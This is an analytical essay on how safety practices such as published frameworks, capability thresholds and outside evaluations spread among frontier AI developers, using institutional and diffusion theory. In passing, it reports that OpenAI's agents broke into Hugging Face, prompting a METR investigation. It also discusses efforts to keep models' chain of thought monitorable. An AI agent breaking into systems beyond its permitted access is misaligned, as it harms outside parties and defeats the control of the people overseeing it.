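Nobody appears to have published a count of the safety staff who moved between frontier developers in 2025 and 2026. The closest figures cover engineers in general and don't separate out safety staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These flows may have changed since.

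A flow this one-sided would do little to spread Anthropic's practices, because only the few who leave would take them elsewhere. The college presidents Kraatz and Moore studied brought practices from their old colleges to their new ones, and engineers who join Anthropic would likewise bring what they learned at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If people also choose Anthropic because they care about safety, as Amodei says many do, their moves will concentrate them in one company and may widen the differences between developers.

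John Schulman is one of the few safety leaders whose moves are easy to trace. He co-founded OpenAI and took responsibility for its safety work in 2024, after the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and return to hands-on technical work. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* reported at the time that he said he was not leaving for lack of support. Anthropic had published its safety framework eleven months earlier, and OpenAI already had one too, so his move can't explain why either company had one. He may have brought methods that neither company has described in public.

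Schulman moved again in 2025, to Thinking Machines, a new AI company where he became chief scientist. He had already worked at two developers with frameworks, but Thinking Machines was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR listed that December. This is only weak evidence against the idea that leaders bring frameworks to their new employers, because such a new company may not have had a model dangerous enough to need one.

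Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak tried to bring a more specific practice to OpenAI. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read them for signs of misbehavior. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, the two led a paper arguing that developers should preserve researchers' ability to do this. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

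In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. The technology publication The Information then claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

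OpenAI said in October that preserving this ability required an industry-wide commitment that included OpenAI. The researchers had joined the company and argued for a commitment, but OpenAI had not yet announced one. Even if it had, the commitment would have been hard to attribute to the new arrivals, because OpenAI already did research on monitoring and some of its leaders had signed the 2025 paper. Greenblatt's proposal had also reached OpenAI even though he did not work there. A deviance discount helped Jonsson's analysts, but it is less likely to help opponents of opaque designs, because gains in a model's abilities show up in test scores that are hard to dismiss.

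A company may adopt a practice after a hire without the hire having caused it. In August 2024, thirteen of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments had no detailed framework. By December 2025, seven of the thirteen had one. If a safety specialist had joined one of the thirteen at random in August 2024 and done nothing, there would still have been a 54 percent chance that the company published a framework within sixteen months.

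The company may also have hired the specialist because it had already decided to write a framework, or it may have done both in response to the Seoul deadline. Since developers publish their frameworks, anyone at the company could have read a rival's. Stronger evidence would be an unusual detail in the framework that the former employer had never made public, or drafts and meeting notes showing who proposed what.

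### The institutions that developers share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit that promotes the safe development of frontier AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information, but Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works.

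DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to become more alike when their managers take part in trade associations. METR's counts from December 2025 fit this. The frameworks of the six companies in the developers' trade association had on average 8.8 of METR's nine common elements, while those of the six other companies averaged 6. But the difference could also arise because the members are among the largest developers and METR took its headings from three of them. G42, which isn't a member, had all nine elements. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades frameworks, helped write G42's, so outside specialists can also supply the standard outline to companies outside the association.

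Evaluators may spread standards more directly than a trade association, because the same few groups work with several developers. CNBC reported that METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, tests models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. People also move between these groups. METR contracted Greenblatt to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and later hired him. Someone who has seen testing at two developers can tell when one falls short, though confidentiality agreements may prevent them from telling that developer what the other does better.

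Fellowships train newcomers to the field together. MATS, a research program in Berkeley, pairs junior researchers with mentors from developers, nonprofits and universities, and Anthropic runs its own fellows program. These programs are the closest thing the field has to a common professional school. There is little public evidence on whether former fellows bring particular safety practices to the companies that hire them.

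Developers also work together directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise. Felstead argues that direct cooperation can go deeper than cooperation through the Forum, with binding commitments and hands-on exchange of expertise. But companies may hold back, Felstead argues, for fear of American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Regulators might see some safety cooperation as an agreement to limit output, divide up a market or share commercially sensitive information. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

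The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon takes nothing away from customers. An agreement to delay new models would make customers wait for better products, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster, and could look to outsiders like a cartel restricting supply. Greenblatt's proposal would fall somewhere in between, since companies would still compete but would give up a type of design that might improve their products.

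Felstead thinks even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation. He wants Congress or the regulators to clarify which forms of cooperation are legal, using existing rules for joint research and information sharing as models. Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate the legal risk, because they can then cite it as a respectable reason to refuse an agreement they didn't want. The law is less of an obstacle to standards that individual researchers hold, because researchers at rival companies can reach the same view of good practice without their employers agreeing to anything.

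### An open letter from rival companies' staff

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked only that the US government support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the pace of the most advanced automated AI development. The letter argued that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

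The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier developers' employees, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Not signing doesn't imply disagreement, since many employees have little to do with research and some may have worried about their jobs.

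People at competing developers described the same danger and asked for the same remedy, which is consistent with what DiMaggio and Powell would expect of a strong profession. But signing such a statement tests professional loyalty only if the signatories risk something by it, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic risked little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, as did Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies told CNN they agreed with the idea. Meta declined to comment and Google did not respond immediately, so employees there had less assurance of their employers' support, though senior people at both had signed too.

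The signatories also agreed on less than one might infer from their number. They asked for the means to slow down later, without saying that anyone should slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz supported the letter and thought this wording allowed people to sign without accepting any particular view of the risks. The Decoder found differences in the signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Schulman hoped companies would begin designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in.

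The letter may have had more effect on how executives talked. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety work can catch up, according to a letter that she and two colleagues later wrote. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September, Amodei used the word in the title of the essay that contained his pledge on embedded evaluators. The executives had other reasons to consider slowing down, including the break-in, so their use of the word is better evidence of how they came to describe the idea than of why they accepted it.

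### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Balesni and Korbak. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had been looking for the source of The Information's story about Astra. In September, its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. The Journal reported that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni said investigators had named that researcher as Greenblatt.

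The table gives the two accounts, which come from the Journal, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Pretexts for punishing them because they spoke out about safety or worked with outside researchers | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information; nothing to do with raising safety concerns |
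| Contact with outsiders | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job; Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt | The mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| Disappearing messages | A basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, according to Korbak | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
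| An executive's email | Wang says she had asked the company to remove her access, opened one message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |
| Evidence | The company put nothing in writing about what they had mishandled | The company generally keeps employment matters private |

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. The public evidence can't settle the dispute. OpenAI has not specified what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in less outspoken employees.

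OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Safety researchers routinely show each other unfinished work, but a company with valuable secrets wants to know exactly what its staff share with outsiders, so the same conversation can be good professional conduct and still breach company policy.

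Established professions have ways of handling such conflicts. Doctors and accountants belong to professional bodies with written codes that define when a duty to the public outweighs an employer's wishes, and these bodies can discipline members who break the code. AI safety researchers have no license or common code, and no outside body could hear this case. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the case and decided it. In their letter to the company, the three asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

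The profession's response was mostly sympathy. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, while those still at the company had not commented. METR, whose investigation Korbak had helped, declined to comment on the dismissals and signed an agreement with OpenAI the following month. It had good reasons to sign, because refusing would have reduced outside scrutiny of the company when the researchers wanted more. But the agreement also shows how little an evaluator can do to punish a developer, even one it believes has treated staff badly.

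OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep its promise on outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If they are, fewer ideas will spread the way Greenblatt's proposal did, through a link one researcher posted for colleagues. More will have to go through official arrangements such as OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo, under which the company approves in advance which employees the evaluators may talk to.

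## Working out which pressure caused the similarity

Outsiders know how Greenblatt's proposal reached OpenAI because a researcher posted a link to it and journalists later reported the story. For most practices, outsiders have no such record and can see only that several companies have similar policies. Suppose three developers define a threshold for help with biological weapons in much the same way. Two may have copied the third, all three may have answered the same government request, or their biologists may have learned to think about the danger from the same colleagues. The three policies could look the same in each case.

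To tell these explanations apart, researchers need other evidence, such as who adopted the threshold first, when the others followed and which words they copied.

### Measures that fit more than one pressure

In 1999, Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed 26 empirical articles that had tried to measure one or more of DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures. They found that the measures researchers used for one pressure could also have reflected another. For example, researchers often measure imitation by the share of other organizations that already have a practice. If an organization becomes more likely to adopt the practice as that share rises, it may be copying the others. But it may instead be responding to customers and regulators who have come to expect the practice, or to professional staff who have come to consider it standard.

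Mizruchi and Fein found that researchers favored imitation over coercion. Boxenbaum and Jonsson agree that imitation has received the most attention, and add that few studies look at how the three pressures interact. This focus could make imitation seem more important than it is. A meta-analysis that pools such studies, like the later one by Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander, is limited to what the original researchers chose to measure.

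The obvious measures of pressure on AI developers can each reflect more than one cause. A researcher might treat a company's signature on the Seoul commitments as a sign of coercive pressure, because governments had asked for it. But the company may have signed because its rivals were signing, or because its safety staff had persuaded its managers. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum could indicate professional ties, or only that the company is a large American developer.

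Schneiberg and Clemens (2006), in *The Typical Tools for the Job*, describe a similar gap in research on national governments. Sociologists have repeatedly shown that international organizations and treaties influence what governments do. One study found that countries belonging to UNESCO were more likely to have education policies in line with its constitution. Researchers have too often assumed that such results show the influence of shared ideas, when a government might also conform to get the money or access that membership brings.

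### The shape of an adoption curve

The timing of adoption gives some information about its cause. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), Everett Rogers popularized the idea that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, in which the share of adopters rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Imitation can explain this shape, because there are few adopters to copy at the beginning and few people left to copy them at the end.

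Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, put this idea into an equation. If F is the share that has already adopted, the share that adopts in the next period is

(p + qF)(1 − F).

The first bracket is the probability that a non-adopter will adopt in the next period, and the second is the share that has not yet adopted. In the first bracket, p is outside influence, which stays the same however many others have adopted, and qF is imitation, which grows with the number of adopters.

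The table applies the equation to three made-up cases. In the first, outside influence is strong (p = 0.4, q = 0.1). In the second, imitation is strong (p = 0.05, q = 0.8). In the third there is no imitation, and p is 0.05 except in period 5, when a deadline raises it to 0.6. Each cell gives the percentage of companies that adopt in that period, with the running total in brackets.

| Period | Strong outside influence | Strong imitation | Deadline in period 5 |
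|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (40) | 5 (5) | 5 (5) |
| 2 | 26 (66) | 9 (14) | 5 (10) |
| 3 | 16 (82) | 14 (27) | 5 (14) |
| 4 | 9 (91) | 19 (47) | 4 (19) |
| 5 | 5 (95) | 23 (69) | 49 (67) |
| 6 | 2 (98) | 19 (88) | 2 (69) |
| 7 | 1 (99) | 9 (97) | 2 (71) |

In period 2 of the imitation case, for example, 5 percent of companies have already adopted, so each remaining company has a 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 9 percent, probability of adopting. Since 95 percent of companies remain, about 9 percent of all companies adopt in that period.

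According to *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007), when q is larger than p, new adoptions rise to a peak and then fall, which produces the S-shaped curve. When q is smaller than p, adoptions are highest at the start and then decline, as ticket sales do for a blockbuster film. The basic model keeps p constant, so it can't represent a deadline. The paper also describes an extended version in which the probability of adoption changes with a seller's prices and advertising, and a researcher could add a deadline in a similar way.

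The dates of the safety frameworks fit the deadline case best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs one at a time between September 2023 and May 2024. In February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published frameworks and xAI published a draft. These six were half of the twelve developers that METR later listed. Constant outside influence would have produced the most adoptions at the beginning. Imitation could explain the slow start, but it would usually have spread the later adoptions over a longer time.

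Schneiberg and Clemens describe a similar pattern among countries. Until the Second World War, 10 to 15 percent of countries per decade adopted international standards for reporting data on education. The rate then jumped, and nearly all the remaining countries soon adopted them too. When different kinds of countries all speed up at the same time, the cause probably lies outside them, but the adoption rate alone doesn't show what it is. The evidence on frameworks is more helpful for identifying the cause, because the companies had promised in writing to publish by a known date.

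Even so, the deadline explains only why many companies published in February 2025. It doesn't explain why they had agreed to it the previous May, when they may have signed partly because their rivals did, or where the contents came from. The Seoul commitments included setting thresholds, and a company in a hurry could consult the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. Companies may therefore have imitated those frameworks even if outside pressure determined when they published their own.

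A comparison with companies that faced no deadline would help. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign the commitments and haven't published frameworks, as one would expect if signing mattered. But companies that already planned to publish had less reason to refuse to sign. A study by David Strang and Patricia Chang suggests a way to reduce this problem. They found that ratifying international labor conventions had less impact on countries that already spent heavily on welfare. If the Seoul commitments had an effect of their own, it should likewise be largest among companies that had done little similar work before.

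### Why a dozen companies are too few

Bass tested his model on eleven consumer durables, each with many buyers. Lilien and colleagues say that fitting the curve requires at least four observations. That is a bare minimum, because the curve has three unknowns (p, q and the number of eventual adopters), which leaves only one observation to check the fit. Schmittlein and Mahajan's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* develops a method for calculating how uncertain the estimates are and how large a sample a forecaster needs.

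More frequent observations can't make up for the small number of companies. Counting frameworks every week would give a researcher more than a hundred observations by the end of 2025, but those observations would still describe only twelve adoptions.

Chance can greatly affect the estimate of q. Suppose four of sixteen companies have a practice, and the true values are p = 0.05 and q = 0.8. Each of the other twelve then has a 25 percent probability of adopting it in the next period, so on average three will. If five adopt it, even a researcher who knew p would calculate that q is 1.47. If only one does, the same calculation gives 0.13. The probability that at most one or at least five will adopt it is 32 percent, even if the companies decide independently. The researcher could therefore easily conclude that imitation was overwhelming, or that there was hardly any.

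The result also depends on which companies the researcher includes. The twelve frameworks cover every company on METR's list, but only 60 percent of the twenty that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and an even smaller share of all companies that train large models. The model also requires the researcher to record whether each company adopted a framework. It's unclear how to count IBM, which summarized its existing practices, or whether to date xAI's adoption from its published draft or its finished framework.

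Lilien and colleagues also warn that most data on how innovations spread come from successful ones, because few people record the sales of products that failed. Safety frameworks likewise attract attention because they spread. If a developer introduced some other precaution in 2023 and nobody copied it, a study of frameworks would miss it and overstate the power of imitation.

These problems would shrink with a thousand developers, but p and q still wouldn't correspond to DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures. A government's demand, an influential research paper, and a company's own discovery that its model was dangerous would all raise p. q would rise both when companies copied others out of uncertainty and when they feared losing customers to rivals that already had the practice.

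### Early adopters and late adopters

In their 1983 study of civil service reform, Tolbert and Zucker found that a city's characteristics helped predict adoption only until about 1915. From this they inferred a two-stage model, in which early adopters want results and later ones want legitimacy.

The study also found that cities adopted the reform quickly under coercive pressure, in states that required it. The reform spread gradually in states that left the choice to cities, and the reasons for adopting it seemed to change over time only there.

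Evidence from hospitals at first supported the model. In *Customization or Conformity*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell studied total quality management, a method of continually improving an organization's work, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored the method to their needs and became more efficient, while later adopters used the standard version and gained legitimacy.

Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss (2009) reused data on these hospitals and reached a different conclusion. They examined the hospitals' motives for adopting the method, whereas Tolbert and Zucker had inferred motives from the characteristics of cities. Hospitals that wanted to perform better tended to want to look good as well. Early adopters saw the method as an opportunity to gain in both ways. Later adopters were more concerned with avoiding losses in performance and image, and saw the method as a response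 to that threat.

This undermines the inference that cities want only legitimacy once their characteristics stop predicting adoption. A late adopter may have a practical reason that the researcher failed to measure. Kennedy and Fiss's evidence is also imperfect, because managers explaining their own decisions may give respectable reasons instead of their real ones, but it is more direct than an inference from the absence of a correlation.

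If the two-stage model applied to AI, the first developers to adopt frameworks would be those whose models were closest to dangerous abilities, and later ones would adopt them whether or not they needed them. The order of adoption roughly fits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the developers with the most capable models, while Cohere, which published later, was further from the frontier. The contents of the frameworks fit less well. If later adopters mainly wanted to look legitimate, they would probably follow the standard outline closely, as the later hospitals did. Some later frameworks have all of METR's common elements, but those of Naver, Nvidia and Cohere lack many of them.

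Kennedy and Fiss's account suggests another possibility, that the early developers wanted both to reduce a danger and to earn a reputation for care, and that the later ones worried about both accidents and embarrassment. If so, asking whether a company published its framework "for safety" or "for show" wrongly assumes that its managers had only one of these motives.

### Explanations without institutional pressure

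Organizations can also become alike without copying one another, obeying an authority or sharing a profession. Max Weber gave the example of people in the street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Each person is responding to the rain and would do the same if alone.

A common shock of this kind could have prompted the early frameworks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its abilities may have persuaded several developers that they needed a policy for dangerous models. If some took months longer than others to write one, they would have published later and looked like imitators. Internal drafts could settle whether they were, but developers don't usually publish them.

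Companies may also reach the same solution separately because they have the same problem. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study by Barbara Levitt and Clifford Nass, who found that college textbooks were more alike in physics than in sociology. Physics was the more mature field, so the result fits DiMaggio and Powell's theory. But physicists also agree on more of the answers, so two authors who never read each other's books would still cover much of the same material. Likewise, any developer worried about biological weapons will probably ask how much its model helps people who couldn't make such weapons alone.

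In another study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite, John Meyer, Richard Scott and David Strang found that the organization of American schooling was more uniform at higher levels of administration, further from the classroom. This suggests a possible test, because similarity caused by a common task should be greatest close to that task. Safety frameworks show the same pattern as the schools, agreeing most on their headings and less on the exact definition of a threshold, where the technical problem should matter most. This is only weak evidence that independent solutions don't fully explain the similarity, because broad headings are easier to match than exact definitions.

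Market competition can also make companies alike, but there is little sign that it did so for safety frameworks. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have stayed in business without one, and most customers can't judge a framework. Competition may matter more for filters and other safeguards that customers notice.

Resource dependence is harder to separate from institutional pressure, and Powell has conceded that coercive pressure sounds much like it. They differ in why a company complies. A company that adopts a practice only to get money from an investor or customer would stop if the money came without that condition, whereas a company under institutional pressure would continue because the practice has come to seem normal. The two look identical while the condition remains in force.

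Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, argued that resource dependence already explains why organizations in similar environments become alike, and that institutional theory adds little to that explanation. They argued that the distinctive puzzle for institutional theory is why organizations in very different environments look the same. On this view, the resemblance between OpenAI and Anthropic is poor evidence for institutional theory, since they share investors, suppliers, customers and a government.

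Developers in other countries, such as G42, Cohere and South Korea's Naver, are a better test. G42's framework has all the common elements, as institutional theory would lead one to expect, but SaferAI helped write it. Naver's and Cohere's frameworks resemble the American ones much less. Even these companies' environments overlap, because all three signed the Seoul commitments.

Tolbert and Zucker also questioned whether copying and efficiency are opposites. Designing a structure from nothing is expensive, and so is adopting one that suits the organization badly. A sensible manager might therefore watch how a structure works at similar organizations before deciding independently whether to adopt it. Even if researchers proved that Microsoft had taken its thresholds from Anthropic or OpenAI, they would still need to find out whether Microsoft had examined how well those thresholds worked.

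### What each explanation predicts about capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are a useful test case because companies have to make many detailed choices when they write them. For each explanation, the table shows the pattern one would expect if it were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Order | Wording | Timing | Who copies whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying under uncertainty | Respected developers first, then those that watch them | Later thresholds repeat earlier ones, including arbitrary details | Gradual, then faster as examples accumulate | Followers copy leaders |
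| Demand from a government | No particular order among companies under the same demand | Close to the official text; varied where the text is loose | Clustered around a deadline | Companies follow the text and need not copy one another |
| Shared professional standards | Companies with the most safety specialists first | Terms and methods from shared papers and evaluators | Soon after papers, joint projects or new hires | Colleagues borrow from one another in any direction |
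| Common shock | Companies that react or write fastest first | The same danger, defined in different ways | Soon after the event, with no deadline | Nobody |
| Independent solutions | Companies whose models first approach the danger | Alike only where the problem has one good answer | As each company's own tests raise concern | Nobody |
| Market competition | Companies whose customers care most about safety | Alike in features that customers can compare | After companies win or lose business over them | Companies copy whoever gains customers |
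| Dependence on resources | Companies that most need a particular backer first | Terms that match a contract or funding condition | Around investments and contract renewals | Companies with the same backer become alike |

The order of publication can't show which of these explanations is right, because at least three rows of the table predict that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would go first. They were the most respected developers, had some of the most capable models and employed many safety specialists. The timing suggests that the companies that published in February 2025 were responding to a government demand, but such a demand can't explain the frameworks published before the Seoul summit.

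The wording of the thresholds is more promising evidence. A shared arbitrary detail suggests copying more strongly than a shared sensible one, just as two students making the same mistake is more suspicious than both giving the right answer, which each could have found alone. Anthropic and Microsoft both refer to people with roughly an undergraduate education in science. That wording is fairly specific, but it is also a natural way to describe someone with some training who isn't an expert, and both companies could have taken it from the same specialists. OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021 is more arbitrary. Google DeepMind uses a similar baseline without that date, which looks more like a shared way of thinking than copied text.

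These comparisons use the wording of December 2025, after several companies had revised their policies. To find out who borrowed from whom, researchers would have to compare every published version in date order and see where each phrase first appeared. They would also have to search the papers and evaluators' reports that the developers' staff were reading at the time, because two companies that share an unusual phrase may both have taken it from one of those documents.

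## Why developers differ and how standards can fall together

Comparing texts can show who borrowed from whom, but not why some companies borrowed nothing. Mistral signed the same commitments in Seoul as Microsoft and still had no framework in June 2026. The comparison also can't show whether borrowing makes the field safer, because companies that watch one another may all tighten their safeguards or all loosen them.

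### Five ways to answer a demand

In 1991 Christine Oliver proposed a scale of five responses to institutional pressure, which Gutiérrez-Rincón (2014) summarizes in *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*. The AI examples in the table are not Oliver's, and the one for avoidance is hypothetical.

| Response | What the organization does | Example |
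|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Adopts what the demand calls for | Amazon signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework |
| Compromise | Conforms in part, or bargains | xAI signed only one chapter of the EU's Code of Practice |
| Avoidance | Arranges its affairs so that it need not conform | A developer keeps its models just below California's computing threshold |
| Defiance | Openly rejects the demand | Meta refused to sign the Code |
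| Manipulation | Tries to change the demand itself | Anthropic published its own proposal for legislation |

Manipulation in this sense includes ordinary, open lobbying. A company can also respond differently to different demands. Anthropic signed the EU's Code but refused to lift its bans on certain military uses.

Oliver listed ten factors that should predict how an organization responds to outside demands. Organizations tend to comply when doing so makes them look legitimate or work better, when they depend on whoever is making the demand, and when the law backs the demand or many others already comply. They tend to resist when different authorities make incompatible demands, or when a demand conflicts with their goals or limits their freedom to decide.

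These factors favor published frameworks over promises to stop training. Governments asked for frameworks, most large Western developers soon had one, and publishing one leaves managers almost as free as before. A firm promise to stop training limits their control over one of their most important decisions.

However, an analyst with ten factors to choose from can usually find one that fits a decision after the fact. Meta may have refused to sign the Code because signing was voluntary, because it disliked the constraints, or because it saw little goodwill to gain. The model would be more convincing if someone used it to predict correctly which developers would refuse the next demand.

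Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos later extended Oliver's model to cover what happens inside an organization. They argued that organizations bargain more readily over means than over goals, and that their response depends on whether anyone inside advocates for the demand. Two developers might therefore answer the same request differently because only one has safety researchers its executives listen to.

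### When competition drives organizations apart

Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, followed 631 private liberal arts colleges in the United States from 1971 to 1986. Many added professional and vocational programs, despite accepted ideas about what such colleges should be. Shifts in what students wanted and differences in the local economy and population strongly predicted these changes. The colleges became less alike over time and generally did not copy the most prestigious among them. Those that broke with tradition did not lose enrollment and were no less likely to survive, and they often did better.

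AI developers also serve different customers, as Cohere's framework for business users shows. But the colleges differed in their courses, which students could easily compare, and customers find safety frameworks much harder to judge. Competition should therefore make developers differ mainly in ways customers notice, such as how often a model refuses a request. Mistral and others have survived without a framework, which fits the finding that colleges did not suffer for being different, though a few companies are very little evidence.

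### Which company could persuade the others

Some managers avoid a practice because they associate it with a cause they don't support. In *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, Briscoe and Safford examined how a controversial practice, offering health and other benefits to employees' domestic partners, spread among large American companies. When a company with a record of resisting activists adopted these benefits, mainstream companies took it as a sign that the practice was no longer contentious. The title refers to President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, which made it easier for other countries to open relations with China because he was a well-known opponent of communism.

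Employee activist groups made adoption more likely in companies prone to activism, but in mainstream companies they made managers more responsive to what other companies had already done. Briscoe and Safford (2018), in *Movement-Led Institutional Change*, added that the kind of uncertainty managers face changes as a practice spreads, and that this affects which of activists, corporate elites or middle managers can influence them.

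Skeptics learn little when Anthropic adopts another precaution, because they expect it to. They would learn more if Meta did, since it refused to sign the EU's Code and has not matched Altman's promise to let evaluators in. If Meta gave METR the access that Anthropic has given it, managers at Microsoft or Amazon could no longer dismiss the idea as something only a safety-minded company would do. The same step by xAI would be less persuasive because its owner, Musk, has warned about AI for years and supported Amodei's call to slow down.

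Meta's adoption of a framework can't show whether this effect operates among developers, because Meta and several others published in the same month, all facing the Seoul deadline. The effect might also work in reverse. A company known for strict commitments could make weaker ones respectable by giving up one of its own.

### How copying can raise or lower standards

Suppose three developers would choose different levels of strictness if they ignored one another. On a scale from 0 to 10, A prefers 9, B prefers 7 and C prefers 4. Each then adjusts to the others by the same rule. The table shows the level they reach, and how it changes if the laxest or the strictest developer becomes less careful.

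| Rule | Preferences of 9, 7 and 4 | C's preference falls to 1 | A's preference falls to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the strictest company | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Move to the average of all three | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Refuse to be stricter than the laxest rival | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Under every rule the three companies become identical, so the variation between them, which DiMaggio and Powell proposed to measure, falls to zero. A researcher who measured only this variation could not tell whether the companies had settled at 9 or at 4.

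The rules differ in whose preferences matter. If everyone matches the strictest company, C's preference has no effect, so safety depends on keeping at least one strict company in the field. If nobody will be stricter than the laxest rival, A's good intentions have no effect. This second rule is a problem for the "race to the top", because a leader can raise other companies' standards only if they are willing to follow it.

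Real companies needn't use the same rule for every practice. They may match the strictest rival on practices that take few resources and the laxest on those that take many. A company may also lower its standards in response to a careless rival but stay a little stricter than that rival. If A and B both agreed to stay one point above the laxest rival, they would settle at 5 while C stayed at 4. Neither would fall to C's level, but A would still have given up four of its nine points.

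### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI adopted a rule of this last kind in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

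The condition about overall risk may restrain OpenAI less than it seems to. Once a careless rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little danger, since anyone who wants that help can already get it. The condition would then be easiest to meet in the same situation that tempts OpenAI to relax its safeguards. If several developers reasoned this way, each could correctly say that it had added only a little risk, even though together they had removed most of the field's safeguards.

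Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, because some safeguards benefit society much less unless everyone has them. This is a reasonable point about theft or misuse, since an attacker can choose the least protected model, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

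### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's original policy had seemed to promise more, stating that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the unconditional commitment to pause, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026).

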